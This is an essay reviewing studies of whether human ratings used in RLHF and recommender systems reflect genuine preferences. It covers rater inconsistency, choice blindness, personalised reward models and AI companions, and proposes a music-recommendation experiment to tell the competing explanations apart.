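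A rater can't prefer one answer to another before she has read them, but she may already prefer short answers to long ones, and that preference could decide her choice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no such prior preference to apply, especially when questions involve values.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw part of their evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored AI answers. They found 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges scored by the same person. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

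The researchers then classified 44 inconsistent cases in which the exchanges were identical. They judged 25 to be "non-attitudes", meaning responses from people with no real opinion, and 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, and the classification relies on the researchers' view of which subjects people could have opinions about. Someone might really dislike a chirpy greeting and still score it differently depending on what she has just read.

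Comparing two options directly may be easier than scoring each out of 100. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair used personal information about them and the other didn't. Three days later, ten people repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called an answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

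This doesn't mean that a model could predict at most 68% of their choices. Suppose a person picks one answer with probability *p* each time, independently of what she picked before:

probability that two choices agree = p² + (1 − p)²

If a person chooses twice between the same two answers, and each time independently has an 80% chance of picking the one she usually prefers, her two choices will agree 68% of the time. A model that always predicted her usual choice would be right 80% of the time. People could also say the answers were about the same, so some of those who didn't repeat their choice may have become indifferent rather than switched to the other answer.

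An 80% tendency could come from a weak preference the person already had, or she could have had no preference beforehand but usually noticed the same things while reading. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on such tendencies. They are more concerned about judgments that change with features a model shouldn't learn, such as wording. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

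People's choices can also change because their goals change. In *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), 19 computer scientists chose what an AI research assistant should do to improve its reports, such as adding a section on datasets. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted a person's choices best when it had all of that person's past choices. But in a follow-up study, users disagreed with some of their earlier choices as their goals changed, which limits how accurate such predictions can be. A researcher who has already found the datasets she needs may no longer want that section, even though her taste in reports is the same.

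Even a consistent rating may not reflect what someone will think after using the answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people often revised their ratings after acting on an AI's advice, particularly their ratings of accuracy and relevance. Much of this change may come from learning how good the advice was. A traveller who wanted accurate directions all along can rate bad ones highly until they lead her to the wrong station.

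### Choice blindness among raters

Raters with firm preferences should notice when they are told they made the opposite choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this with 50 people recruited online, who each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After ten of the choices, a new page showed them an answer, said it was the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify it. On four of those ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

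People explicitly objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the page displayed an answer that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% of swaps that passed without objection overstates how many swaps people missed. Some awareness of the swaps was shown by 40% of participants, and nine of those who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications also drew on the answer the person had chosen before the swap. Participants may have noticed something odd but carried on with a paid task. The page also didn't let them compare the two answers again, so forgetting could explain some of the misses.

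The swaps came after people had made their choices, so a rater who missed one had still given the label she meant to give. The 91% therefore isn't an error rate for labels, although Wu treats the result as a threat to training data. Participants also didn't compare the answers again later, so the experiment can't show whether defending the rejected answer made them like it more, as happened in earlier experiments with photographs of faces.

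A separate experiment by Wu shows why unreliable labels would be hard to spot. Reversing 10% of the labels in a training set lowered one reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing half the labels leaves no information in them, and using the resulting reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than choosing at random. The model's scores for the chosen answers still rose as it had more to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the answers were improving.

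### Changing how people express their preferences

Some researchers deliberately influence raters. A training algorithm has to assume how people turn what they value into choices, and if the assumption is wrong, the algorithm learns the wrong values. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the assumption rather than change the assumption.

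They taught participants a driving game in which moving costs points and reaching the destination earns many. Participants then compared short stretches of driving. Suppose one car collects three coins while heading away from the destination, and another collects none but drives straight towards it. Someone who counts the points so far will favour the first car, while someone who judges the quality of the decisions will favour the second. The researchers tried to move people towards each way of choosing:

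| Intervention | People per group | Did choices shift towards counting points? | Did choices shift towards judging decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the relevant figure for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to use that figure | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Slightly | Not detectably |

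In the last experiment, the control group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" and another group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" It is unsurprising that different questions would get different answers. But a reward model learns only from the answers, so either set would count as evidence of what people value.

This is direct evidence that the way researchers ask for preferences can shape the data, but it doesn't show that the researchers changed what people wanted, because the game's points stayed the same and everyone had learned them. The interventions usually helped the algorithm recover those points, although it did worse with choices from people taught to count points than with the control group's choices. The participants were judging driving on a grid, so the effects could be larger or smaller when people compare an assistant's answers.

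### Predicting one person's choices

A personalised reward model is trained to predict what a particular user would choose. Many work like matrix factorisation, except that a neural network calculates each answer's numbers from its text, so the system can score an answer that nobody has rated. A few comparisons may be enough to estimate a new user's numbers, because the system has already learned what each number measures from other people's choices.

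Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, trained a model to adapt quickly to people who weren't in its training data. They tested it on PRISM and on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, used a similar method to write tailored answers for 28 volunteers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead used what an assistant remembered about each user, without any of that user's own comparisons.

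| Study | Information about the new user | Result | Baseline | Had she already read the test answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | About three conversations | 65.2% of choices predicted | 64.2%, from one model for everyone | Yes |
| Cai and colleagues, Reddit | 50 comparisons | 69.6% of choices predicted | 67.8%, from one model for everyone | Yes |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 15 comparisons | Tailored answers won 67% of the time | GPT-4o's standard answers | No |
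| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Personal memories | 72.8% of choices predicted | 58.8%, from existing reward models | Yes |

In the three rows marked "Yes", people had compared the test answers before the researchers ran the model, so its predictions couldn't have influenced their choices. The researchers also hid those choices from the model, so it couldn't copy them. But the model only recovered choices people had already made and did not forecast their reactions to something new.

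The PRISM baseline is a good test of personalisation because, like a film's general popularity, it predicts choices without information about the individual. Adding that information raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so nearly all the model's accuracy came from preferences that most people share. The gain was slightly larger on Reddit, where the model had more comparisons from each person.

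The researchers measured the 72.8% only on clear preferences, where someone had called one answer much better. They had also trained their model on other participants' comparisons of the same kind, while the existing reward models had no such training, so the 14-point gap includes the benefit of learning what people in general think about an assistant's use of personal memories.

Shenfeld and colleagues came closest to predicting reactions to something new. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers without knowing that the system was learning from the first 15. Each of the other 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's standard answer and a version tailored to the volunteer. Volunteers chose the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), so the tailored versions probably did appeal more.

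However, personalisation may not be why the volunteers preferred the tailored answers. If nearly everyone likes slightly warmer or better organised answers, a system could beat GPT-4o by making the same changes for all 28 people. Comparing each volunteer's tailored answers with answers tailored to someone else would test this. The volunteers also didn't predict which kind of answer they would prefer, so the system may have learned only preferences they already knew they had, such as a liking for short answers in someone who always asks for them.

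*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports about 70% accuracy after only ten comparisons, but its "users" were formulas that rewarded or penalized features such as length. The result shows that the method can recover a fixed preference from a few choices, but it can't show whether real people have such preferences before they choose.

### When the assistant's text changes people's views

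An assistant's answers can influence people whether or not a reward model helped shape those answers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a reply to a social media post. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side of the argument, and a control group wrote without one. The biased suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

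*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but its suggestions determined which ideas they considered. A writer who agreed with arguments on both sides might use only those from one, because the assistant never suggested the others. This is mainly a matter of exposing and informing, like a playlist that contains only one kind of music. The study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect, and its explanation may not apply to assistants without a strong slant.

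In the 2023 experiment, the researchers set the assistant's bias themselves, so the result is evidence about the influence of text, not of a reward model's prediction. A reward model would be responsible for such a change only if training on its scores had made the assistant favour one side. Even then, users would be responding to the arguments they read, not to a prediction about themselves.

### Whether people come to want something different

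People use AI companions for months, which gives their wants more time to change. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), one user began by asking for a cookie recipe and came to rely on several assistants for emotional support. Others used a companion less after a difficult period ended. The first user may have developed a new want or found a new way to meet an old one. If the user was already lonely when asking for the recipe, the assistants didn't create the wish for company.

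*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) followed 16 young adults who were or had been in relationships with AI companions, using diaries and interviews. Some found the limits and demands of human partners harder to accept afterwards. That is closer to a change in taste, because it concerns how they respond to other people, not just how often they open an app. But the study relied on participants' own accounts and had no comparison group.

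A larger study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how large a part chatbots played in people's lives, and how much people treated them as companions and confided in them. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The study didn't assign people to use companions, so it can't establish that using them caused these changes. Someone whose friends have moved away may confide in a chatbot more without valuing it more. The 63% who didn't return may also have included many who had lost interest.

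The largest body of evidence that people's standards change comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on unchanged models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, which suggests that individuals were becoming harder to please.

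In 2024, people rejected both answers more often, but when they picked a winner, the stronger model's share of the votes showed no trend. Chen and colleagues think better AI elsewhere had raised people's expectations. In support of this, people who first voted in 2024 were stricter from their first recorded vote than those who had started in 2023, so the change didn't come only from using the site.

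A reward model that learns only which of two answers people prefer would miss a rise in a user's standards, because applying a higher standard to both answers leaves the difference between their scores the same. Even after the user stops finding either answer good enough, the model could still predict which one she will choose.

### Anticipating a preference that has not formed

A reward model can give a high score to an answer that nobody has read, and users may then like it. The simplest explanation is that they already preferred clear and accurate answers, and the model gave this one a high score for those qualities. When an answer's style is new to someone, the model may instead have predicted that they were disposed to like it, based on how similar people reacted. The personalised models have provided little evidence that they can detect such a disposition in one person, since on PRISM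 they barely improved on a single model for everyone.

None of these studies asked users to predict their own reactions before reading an answer, so they can't show that a reward model predicted a user's taste better than she could. They also didn't give people assistants that differed only in their reward models and check months later whether people's preferences had moved towards what each model rewarded. The rise in the taste for bulleted lists from 69% to 75% is therefore still an invented example, and it isn't known how often something like it happens.

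## An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

No experiment so far has measured everything needed to explain why the listener came to love the band in her playlist. The MovieLens researchers withheld films at random, but did not report whether people liked the recommended films more. The researchers who altered predicted ratings for jokes and television programmes never measured liking again later, with the ratings out of sight. A single experiment could do both, and could also record what people expected beforehand. It would have to distinguish four explanations:

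- *Latent preference:* she already had a taste for songs of this kind without being aware of it, and the service found a song that satisfied it.
- *Information:* the recommendation changed what she believed about the song, which led her to play it, while her tastes stayed the same.
- *Encounter:* she had no such taste but was ready to acquire it, and would have come to like the song however she met it.
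- *Selection or label:* she likes the song because of how the service chose, repeated or described it, and would have liked it less otherwise.

Several of these could be true at once, for different listeners or different songs, so the experiment should estimate how much each contributes.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for a song that the service ranks highly for a listener. "Liking" means how much she likes the song weeks later, when she hears it without seeing a label.

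| Condition | Latent preference | Information | Encounter | Selection or label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld until the last session | Her earlier choices already favour songs like it | She expects no more of it than before | Her earlier choices show nothing, and liking begins when she hears it | She likes it less than recommended songs |
| She forecasts her liking first | No change in liking | No change in liking | The question may act as a small encounter and raise liking | No change in liking |
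| Met by another route, no label | Same liking as for recommended songs | Lower expectations, but the same liking once she hears it | Same liking as for recommended songs | Less liking than for recommended songs |
| Recommended, no rating | Same liking as by another route | Higher expectations, same liking | Same liking as by another route | More liking than by another route |
| Recommended, true rating | Same liking as without a rating | Expectations move towards the rating, same liking | Same liking as without a rating | More liking if the rating is high |
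| Recommended, altered rating | Same liking as with the true rating | Expectations follow the false number, liking doesn't | Same liking as with the true rating | Liking follows the false number |
| Another person's selection, labelled as hers | Less liking than for her own selection | High expectations, then disappointment | Less liking than for her own selection | About the same liking as for her own selection |

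The latent preference and encounter explanations lead to the same prediction for another person's selection because, under both, the service picked songs that suit this particular listener. Their predictions differ only in the first two rows, so they are the hardest pair to separate.

### Building the experiment

Songs suit this experiment better than films because people can play a whole song in a few minutes. The researchers can decide which songs each person hears instead of waiting for people to choose.

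Each participant first rates about 50 songs so that the system can learn something about her taste. The researchers should pick these songs at random and check that features such as guitar and brass don't always occur together. Otherwise the system would have the same trouble telling the features apart as the listener in the model by Della Lena and colleagues.

The system then predicts how she would rate several hundred songs that she is unlikely to know. Before she hears any of the songs, the researchers give these predictions to a third party for safekeeping, without showing them to her or to the staff who run the sessions. They also give the third party a simpler set of predictions, based only on how generously she rates songs and how popular each song is.

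A random half of the participants now read a short description of each song's instruments, tempo and style, then forecast how much they will like the song and say how sure they are. The other half read nothing. Making a forecast may lead people to start forming a view of the song, and comparing the two halves shows whether it does. The description needs to be specific, because a vague one would make people seem to know less about their own tastes than they do.

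Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, has already measured people's preferences before giving them recommendations. The study asked people for the smallest sure payment they would take instead of a 50% chance of $10. Someone who doesn't mind risk would say $5, and someone who dislikes it would say less, such as $3. Schleef used the answers of 284 people to rank lotteries for each of them with two algorithms. One ranked the lotteries by how well they suited the person, and the other also favoured lotteries that cost the platform less.

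People picked the top lottery 45% of the time with the first algorithm and 21% with the second. With the second, they chose lotteries worth 70 cents less on average. Schleef had measured their attitudes to risk beforehand, and so could judge both algorithms by preferences that neither had influenced. But without a second measurement at the end, the experiment can't show whether 20 rounds of recommendations changed those attitudes. The lotteries also came with exact odds, whereas people may not know from a song's description whether they will like it.

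Schleef's participants were willing to pay an average of 14 cents to raise their chance of getting the algorithm that suited them better, but the amount was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. So asking people whether a service understands their taste isn't enough.

Next, the researchers sort each participant's songs into groups of five with nearly the same predicted rating, much as the MovieLens experiment did with films, and randomly give each song in a group a different treatment:

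- The service withholds the song until the last session.
- She hears it in what seems to be an ordinary radio programme, with only the artist and title.
- The service plays it with the caption "picked for you".
- The service adds its true predicted rating to the caption.
- The service adds a rating that is one star too high or too low.

Except for the withheld song, she should hear each song equally often and in full. Otherwise the recommended songs might do better only because she heard them more.

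The wording of the caption may also matter. In research that Penn State describes, people who believed that a system used collaborative filtering thought more highly of its recommendations than people who believed it matched the content of items. They trusted it more even when it didn't make the best recommendations. The experiment should therefore use one caption throughout, or vary the wording at random as another condition.

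### Giving people someone else's selection

A separate group of participants gets songs that the system picked for another participant, with the same captions. Random songs would be a poorer comparison because they might be worse or fit together badly. If each list goes once to the participant it was picked for and once to a stranger, both groups hear the same songs overall, and differences in quality cancel out.

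In *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps*, Pieritz, Khwaja and colleagues (2021) used a simpler version of this idea. They told people that an app's suggestions reflected their personality, but the app picked them at random from 102 activities. A control group wasn't told this. Random selection ensured that the app didn't serve some people better than others, which would have confused the results. But nobody received personalised suggestions, so the study couldn't compare the effect of being told that suggestions are personalised with the effect of actually personalising them.

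Swapping lists between listeners, and showing each list both with and without a caption, would separate the effect of the system's knowledge of the listener from the effect of the caption. In an invented example, listeners rate the lists recommended for them 3.8 stars without a caption and 4.0 with one, and rate other people's lists 3.2 without and 3.4 with. The system's knowledge would then add 0.6 stars and the caption 0.2.

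If two participants have similar tastes, swapping their lists will change little. The sealed predictions can account for this because they include an estimate of how much each person would like the songs on the other's list. Liking should fall most where that estimate is lowest.

The swap can also show whether a selection changes someone's taste beyond the songs it contains. After six weeks of listening to songs selected for a folk lover, a participant can rate folk songs she has never heard. If she likes them more than similar people who got their own selections do, the weeks of folk have probably shaped her taste. This result would not show that only a recommender can have that effect, since a friend's record collection might have done the same.

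### Measuring liking twice

Participants rate each song right after hearing it and again about six weeks later. The service doesn't recommend the songs between the two ratings, and the player shows no captions or predictions during the second. In the second session, participants also hear the withheld songs for the first time. To check the star ratings, participants choose a few songs to keep, since people who merely copied a number would have no reason to keep the song.

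Because the experiment deceives participants, the researchers must eventually tell them that the ratings they saw were false. Telling a random half before they give their final ratings, and the other half afterwards, would help show whether the false ratings changed people's taste. Someone who remembers a song as "the one with 4.5 stars" may still be treating the number as information, and should correct her rating when she learns that it was false. If she still likes the song just as much, the number probably changed her taste.

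### Results that would refute each explanation

The latent preference explanation fails if the sealed predictions are no more accurate than predictions based on popularity and generosity. It also fails if a listener's own forecasts are as accurate as the system's.

The information explanation requires recommendations to change what people expect. If participants choose to play recommended songs more often but their expectations haven't changed, something else must be influencing their choice. If the false ratings still have an effect after participants have heard the whole song and learned that the ratings were false, information can't explain that effect either.

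If people like captioned songs more than songs from the radio programme after hearing both equally often, the caption has contributed and the encounter alone doesn't explain their preference. If they like both equally, that counts against the selection-or-label explanation, but only if the estimate is precise. A 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.05 to 0.08 stars would rule out any effect of practical interest, but an interval from −0.3 to 0.4 would be too wide to settle the question.

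### How many people the experiment needs

A study has 80% power if it would detect a real difference of a given size four times out of five. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with independent observations, the number needed in each group to compare two percentages is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The number needed to compare two average ratings is:

n = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

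The 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and 80% power. The percentages in the table are the shares of withheld, recommended and asked-about films that MovieLens users watched. A pair is one person and one item.

| Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.2% against 3.2% consumption | About 840 pairs |
| 1.2% against 1.4% consumption | About 50,000 pairs |
| 0.35 stars, with a standard deviation of 1 | About 128 ratings |
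| 0.1 stars, with a standard deviation of 1 | About 1,570 ratings |

A modest study can therefore measure how a recommendation affects what people play, but not the effect of merely asking about a song. The comparison that Aridor and colleagues preferred had roughly 31,000 pairs in each set. If those pairs were independent, even that experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 percentage points, although it did detect one. A large company could easily run an experiment large enough to measure both effects. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week randomised experiment, with about a million users in each of eight groups, that Netflix used to check its viewing model.

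The ratings in this experiment would not be independent, because some people rate everything generously. Suppose that each participant rates 10 songs per condition and that two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. When the researchers compare people who got their own selections with people who got someone else's, each extra rating from the same person adds less than a rating from a new person would. For a difference of 0.35 stars, each group needs:

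128 × [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2] = about 360 ratings, or 36 people

The captions are different, because each participant hears songs both with and without them. The researchers can compare her with herself, so her generosity cancels out:

128 × (1 − 0.2) = about 102 ratings per condition, or 11 people

Eleven people would be far too few in practice. The calculation assumes that a caption affects everyone equally, but in the joke experiment some people followed the displayed ratings closely and others ignored them. If the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.4 stars, the experiment needs 21 people instead of 11, and it would need at least 11 however many songs each person rated. A lasting effect is also likely to be smaller than 0.35 stars. On the same assumptions, detecting an effect of 0.1 stars takes about 250 people for the captions and 440 in each group for the swapped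 selections.

Some researchers have found that studies lose little by using fewer people and more trials per person. *Power Contours* cites simulations in which this barely changed a study's power, but the simulations assumed that the effect went in the same direction for everyone. Most of the paper's own examples also repeated identical stimuli, whereas a person can hear a song for the first time only once.

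The songs are a sample as well. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, warn that most power formulas don't cover studies that show a sample of items to a sample of people. For reaction-time experiments, they recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 items. Their warning also applies to song ratings, though that figure doesn't. If only a few songs appear in each condition, one unusually catchy song could produce the result.

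### What could distort the results

The participants' tastes will already reflect what other services have played them, and random assignment can't remove this earlier influence. Lemire (2008), in *What makes recommender systems work?*, similarly described collaborative filtering as circular, because people like things partly because they think similar people like them. Lemire proposed testing this by isolating people, collecting their opinions and predicting their tastes without telling them the predictions. Lemire expected the predictions to be poor but offered no data. Researchers can't isolate anyone that completely, but they can compare people who have used streaming services for years with people who have hardly used them.

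Participants may also adapt their behaviour to the algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), using a music player they built. All 657 people in the analysis heard randomly chosen songs. The researchers told some that the algorithm would give the most weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give the most weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs in five minutes, and the second group 6.4.

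People may not have been just doing what the instructions seemed to ask. The second group also used the like and dislike buttons less than people who had heard nothing about the algorithm, although their instructions didn't mention the buttons. People who expected personal recommendations at the end skipped more songs within the first five seconds, apparently to give the algorithm more to learn from. Nearly half the participants said they did similar things on real services. Some ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't get too many more like them.

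A like or a skip is therefore an unreliable measure of enjoyment, especially if the conditions give people different ideas about the algorithm. Participants in the new experiment should know that their final ratings won't affect any recommendations.

Dropout is a bigger danger for the swapped selections than for the captions. In the MovieLens experiment, 290 of the 1,452 people who enrolled later opted out, 107 of them in the first week. Suppose 100 people get someone else's songs and would rate them 3.2 stars on average. If the 40 who like them least would have averaged 2.6 but leave, the remaining 60 will average 3.6, and the swapped selection will look almost as good as the listeners' own. The researchers should pay people to attend the last session even if they stopped using the player weeks earlier, and report how much the results could change if those who never came back had disliked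 everything.

Someone who ignores a question about a horror film may still know that she hates horror, so a missing answer doesn't mean that she is unaware of her taste. When MovieLens asked people on its home page about films they hadn't seen, 98.8% of about three million prompts got no answer. GroupLens, the research group that runs the site, records these as non-responses, separately from answers saying that the user hasn't seen the film.

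A "no" also doesn't always mean that an item is new to someone. In *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), 284 of the "not seen" answers came less than a day before the same person rated the film. In 202 of those cases the gap was under half an hour, which is too short to watch a film. In another 238 cases, the person had rated the film at least a month, and typically about four years, before saying they hadn't seen it. Some people had presumably forgotten the film, and others may have clicked the wrong button. Using recently recorded songs by unknown bands would reduce this problem, and the experiment should ask participants after each hearing whether they recognised the song.

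### Why a latent preference is hard to separate from a readiness

Suppose the service's sealed predictions beat both popularity and the listeners' own forecasts, people dislike other people's selections, and captions make no difference. These results would clearly favour the explanation that the service finds songs to suit each listener, but they wouldn't show whether she already liked that kind of song or was only ready to start liking it.

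The withheld songs can't show whether the recommender predicts a listener's preferences or forms them. We can't measure her response to a song until she hears it, and hearing it may create the preference it was supposed to reveal.

Indirect evidence can still make one answer more likely. A latent preference should have affected her behavior before the experiment, so the researchers can look at what she did then. If she replayed songs with close harmonies, searched for them and kept them when she cleared out her library, she probably already had a taste for them. It would also help to know what she gave up for them, such as better sound quality or songs by a singer she loves.

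They could also have the player leave out every song with close harmonies for three weeks, for a random half of the listeners the system expects to like such songs. If these listeners already have the preference, they should skip more songs or go looking for others, even though they can't say what is missing. If they are only ready to acquire it, they should be no less satisfied than before. For the other half, the player should leave out songs with an equally common feature that the system doesn't expect them to care about, because people might get restless whenever their music becomes less varied.

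How quickly she comes to like the song is weaker evidence than her earlier choices, because someone can acquire a taste in three minutes.

### A cheaper first test on MovieLens

Researchers can test part of the claim without recruiting anyone. The public MovieLens data on people's expectations include both the user's forecast and the site's prediction for the same film. For films the user later rated, researchers can check which was closer to the actual rating. If the site's prediction is usually closer, the site may be detecting tastes that users don't know they have.

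Chen and colleagues have already made this comparison. They used 551 forecasts by 277 users, each followed by a rating at least a day later. Because MovieLens is only one system, they also trained their own recommenders on up to 33 million ratings, including all the user's ratings from before the forecast. One used matrix factorisation, another used the user's ratings of similar films, and a third combined all the predictions with facts about the film and the user.

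| Forecaster | Correlation with the later rating | Correlation for the pair-specific part | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 72% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 64% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 66% |

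A latent preference should appear in the pair-specific part, and users predicted that part better than every system did. This is strong evidence against the popular idea that algorithms generally predict people's tastes better than people do.

The systems did better at ranking one person's films, where the trained recommenders were statistically indistinguishable from the users. They also matched or beat users on films the users had rated earlier but said they hadn't seen. Those films were mostly well known, and the users had rated a great many films, so the systems had plenty of data.

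For latent preferences, the most interesting question is whether a recommender's predictions contain information that the user's own forecast lacks. A regression on the user's forecast and the predictions of MovieLens and matrix factorisation suggests that they do, since matrix factorisation had about as much weight as the user's forecast. But when Chen and colleagues tested this on users whose ratings they had left out of the model, adding all the systems' information to the users' forecasts and stated certainty didn't detectably reduce the error. By contrast, adding the users' forecasts to the systems' information reduced the squared error by 26%.

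The result doesn't seem to come from the forecasts influencing the later ratings, for example through people remembering the number they had given. When at least a month had passed, the users' forecasts still had a correlation of 0.69 with their ratings, against 0.55 for matrix factorisation.

A more serious problem is that people chose which films to watch, as they did in the earlier MovieLens experiment. They later rated about 10% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one star. Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of films people rarely rated, and the users kept their lead. But this correction works only if the films people skipped would have turned out much like similar ones they watched.

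In the song experiment, people would forecast how much they would like each song and then hear it regardless of their forecast. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of design. It would also provide far more cases in which people have little idea what to expect. Of the 551 forecasts, only 87 came from users who rated their certainty at one of the two lowest levels. Users still did better than matrix factorisation on these, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.35, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These cases are the closest to the claim that a system can predict people's preferences before they are aware of them, but there are too few to test it.
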